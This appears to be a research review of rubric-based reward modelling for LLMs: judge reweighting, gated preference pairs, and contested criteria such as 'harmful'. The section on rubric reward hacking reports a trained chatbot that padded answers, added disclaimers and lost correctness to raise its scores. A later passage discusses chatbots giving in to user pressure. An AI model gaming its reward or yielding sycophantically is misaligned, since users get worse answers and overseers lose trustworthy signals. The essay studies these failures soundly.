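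A developer could instead list the important attributes in a prompt and let the judge apply them. When Cao and colleagues gave both methods the same six attributes, reweighting was 1.8 to 2.8 points better on three judges and about tied on the fourth. On the smallest judge, the prompt improved accuracy even though it moved the judge's implied weights further from the weights that best fit the labels. Naming a criterion in a rubric evidently gives only loose control over its weight.

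The experiment doesn't show that the new weights are generally better. The reference labels include human choices, model choices and benchmark answers, and reweighting moves a judge towards whichever labels are used to fit the weights. If the weights were fitted to the Nectar dataset, where the more verbose answer usually wins, the judge would reward verbosity. Reweighting is therefore an easy way to implement a standard, but someone still has to choose it.

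Personalising a judge this way may also take too many labels. Personalising with 32 labels made two of the four judges slightly worse, and most PRISM participants made fewer than 32 comparisons. Fitting fewer weights would help, as Movva and colleagues found when they adjusted only the weight on prose.

### A gate on the training data

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied a gate when choosing preference pairs instead of when calculating the reward. They trained a model that answers questions about images. For each question, other models wrote a rubric of "essential" criteria, which covered the core of the question, and "additional" criteria, which covered things such as supporting details. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. A judge scored 32 answers per question, giving no, half or full credit on each criterion.

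The chosen answer had to get full credit on every essential criterion, except that it could get half credit on one. The rejected answer had to fail an essential criterion outright or get half credit on at least two. Their weighted totals also had to differ by a minimum margin. Extra details could therefore widen the gap between two answers but couldn't turn a flawed answer into the chosen one.

On the researchers' own benchmark, the model averaged 59.48 before training and 61.01 after. When they trained it without the rule about essential criteria, it averaged 58.36, which is worse than before training. This supports using gates rather than plain sums, though it is a single comparison on an in-house test.

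All the criteria were supposed to be objective, so the experiment doesn't cover personal taste. This rule would also remove taste from the data. B against C would qualify as a training pair because C has an error, but B against A wouldn't, since both are correct. To learn what person 2 likes, a developer would need a second set of pairs in which both answers pass the gate. Those pairs would also be the cleanest evidence of taste, as long as the gate catches differences in quality.

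### Rubrics that reward adding things

A gate can enforce only the written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on medical and science questions using detailed rubrics. They had three stronger models compare its answers with those of the original chatbot, once with the rubric and once without.

In the medical run with the more reliable training judge, the evaluators preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

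Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that require an answer to include something, and less than 9% went to criteria that require it to be correct throughout or to leave something out.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
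| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or clear communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Nothing unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No errors or contradictions | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The chatbot improved most on disclaimers, which it could add to almost any answer. Answers that met more of the "contain something" criteria contained more incorrect claims because they made more claims overall, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed.

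Style criteria rose by only 5.7 points, so this study doesn't show that they are especially easy to exploit. Many require things like language a layperson can understand, which takes more than an extra sentence. Personal criteria also vary in how much work they take to meet. "Relates the answer to the user's interests" is closer to a criterion that asks for a disclaimer, because a chatbot can meet it with the kind of opening remark that people in the study by Zhang, Liu and August barely valued.

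The rubrics also included a personal preference for longer answers, although no criterion mentioned length. They rewarded adding material and gave little weight to leaving it out, so they favoured person 1's long answers over person 2's brief ones. A personal criterion such as "is brief" would be weighed against dozens of others that each reward another sentence.

The evaluators' instructions may explain part of the 78.4% preference for the original chatbot. The prompt without the rubric asked for a conciseness score and told them to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. But these instructions don't explain the additional errors.

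Better judging reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, overall quality dropped more than twice as much as with the better judge. GPT-4o mini credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria that most of the stronger judges rejected. Its most common mistake was passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. One such mistake on a gate would restore all of C's personal points.

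### When a shared preference isn't quality

All these designs assume that someone has put the right criteria in the general group. Movva and colleagues' analysis of Chatbot Arena shows what can go wrong when a developer treats whatever most people prefer as general.

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature on Arena votes, lowering an answer's predicted win rate by 31% after adjusting for length. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied with harmful content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

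The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, which the paper reports as a 37% improvement, meaning percentage points. Guessing on this test scores 25%. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

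Researchers decided that the voters were wrong, and the benchmark's developers had decided the same. The higher score therefore shows that the reward model learned the new standard, but it isn't evidence that the standard is right. The case for the standard is still strong here, because instructions for hurting someone affect people who never voted.

Different groups of annotators would also have produced different "general" criteria. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. In Community Alignment, annotators rejected answers that stressed environmental sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could then penalize any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks about it.

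Developers also have to decide which disagreements to personalise. Movva and colleagues chose formatting because people disagree about it and personalising it carries little risk. They did not personalise political and other value-laden features, to avoid creating echo chambers. Some criteria therefore belong in neither group, because people disagree about them but a developer may have good reasons not to personalise them.

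### The case against a single reading

A developer might put "is not harmful" in the gate and define it precisely so that judges agree. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this can hide a legitimate disagreement. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one of a term's several defensible meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work out its meaning.

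"Harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful. A definition can specify one of these, but the judge model still has to decide borderline cases. Its verdict then looks like a neutral application of the rubric, although it made a value judgment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which judge models applied Anthropic's written principles. The judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and propose making the rules more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see a question on which reasonable people differ. They would be just as worried if every judge had agreed, because the agreement would hide the choice being made between reasonable views.

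This objection is weaker for criteria that evidence can settle. For example, there is no need to preserve several readings of whether 150 milliequivalents is the right dose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful, and their paper classifies risks but does not measure harm. The objection matters most for a gate on a contested value, where one reading can reduce an answer's reward to zero.

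In one remedy from content moderation, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy. A developer could do the same for a gate, so that borderline answers go to people instead of failing automatically.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, propose three ways to keep several readings in the score itself. Their rubric checks whether a chatbot changes its position for good reasons or just because the user insists, and they recognise that people differ about what counts as a good reason.

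The psychiatrists' dispute over "boundaries" can illustrate the options. A reply that recommends professional help but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI would meet psychiatrist A's standard but not psychiatrist C's.

| What the developer reports | Result for this reply |
|---|---|
| A range across reasonable judges | between fail and pass |
| A stated perspective | pass by A's standard, fail by C's |
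| A distribution matching the service's users | 70% pass, if 70% of users share A's standard |

Each option leads to a different reward. With a range, a cautious developer could require a pass under every reasonable reading, or ignore the criterion when the readings conflict. A stated perspective suits a service that has publicly adopted one standard. A distribution preserves the disagreement unless it is averaged. If a 70% pass rate becomes a reward of 0.7, a reply that divided people gets the same score as one that everybody found fairly good, as it would in a pooled reward model.

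Vishwarupe and colleagues haven't tested these options against each other, and their study illustrates the pressure to settle on one reading. In a pilot, their coders agreed too little about why a chatbot had changed its position. The researchers tightened the rubric, partly by telling coders to record unclear cases as the chatbot giving in to pressure, and agreement then passed their threshold.

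Under the new rules, coders judged only 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes of position to be principled. The paper calls its rates of principled change upper bounds, but counting unclear cases as giving in should make those rates too low. Coding the unclear cases both ways would have produced a range.
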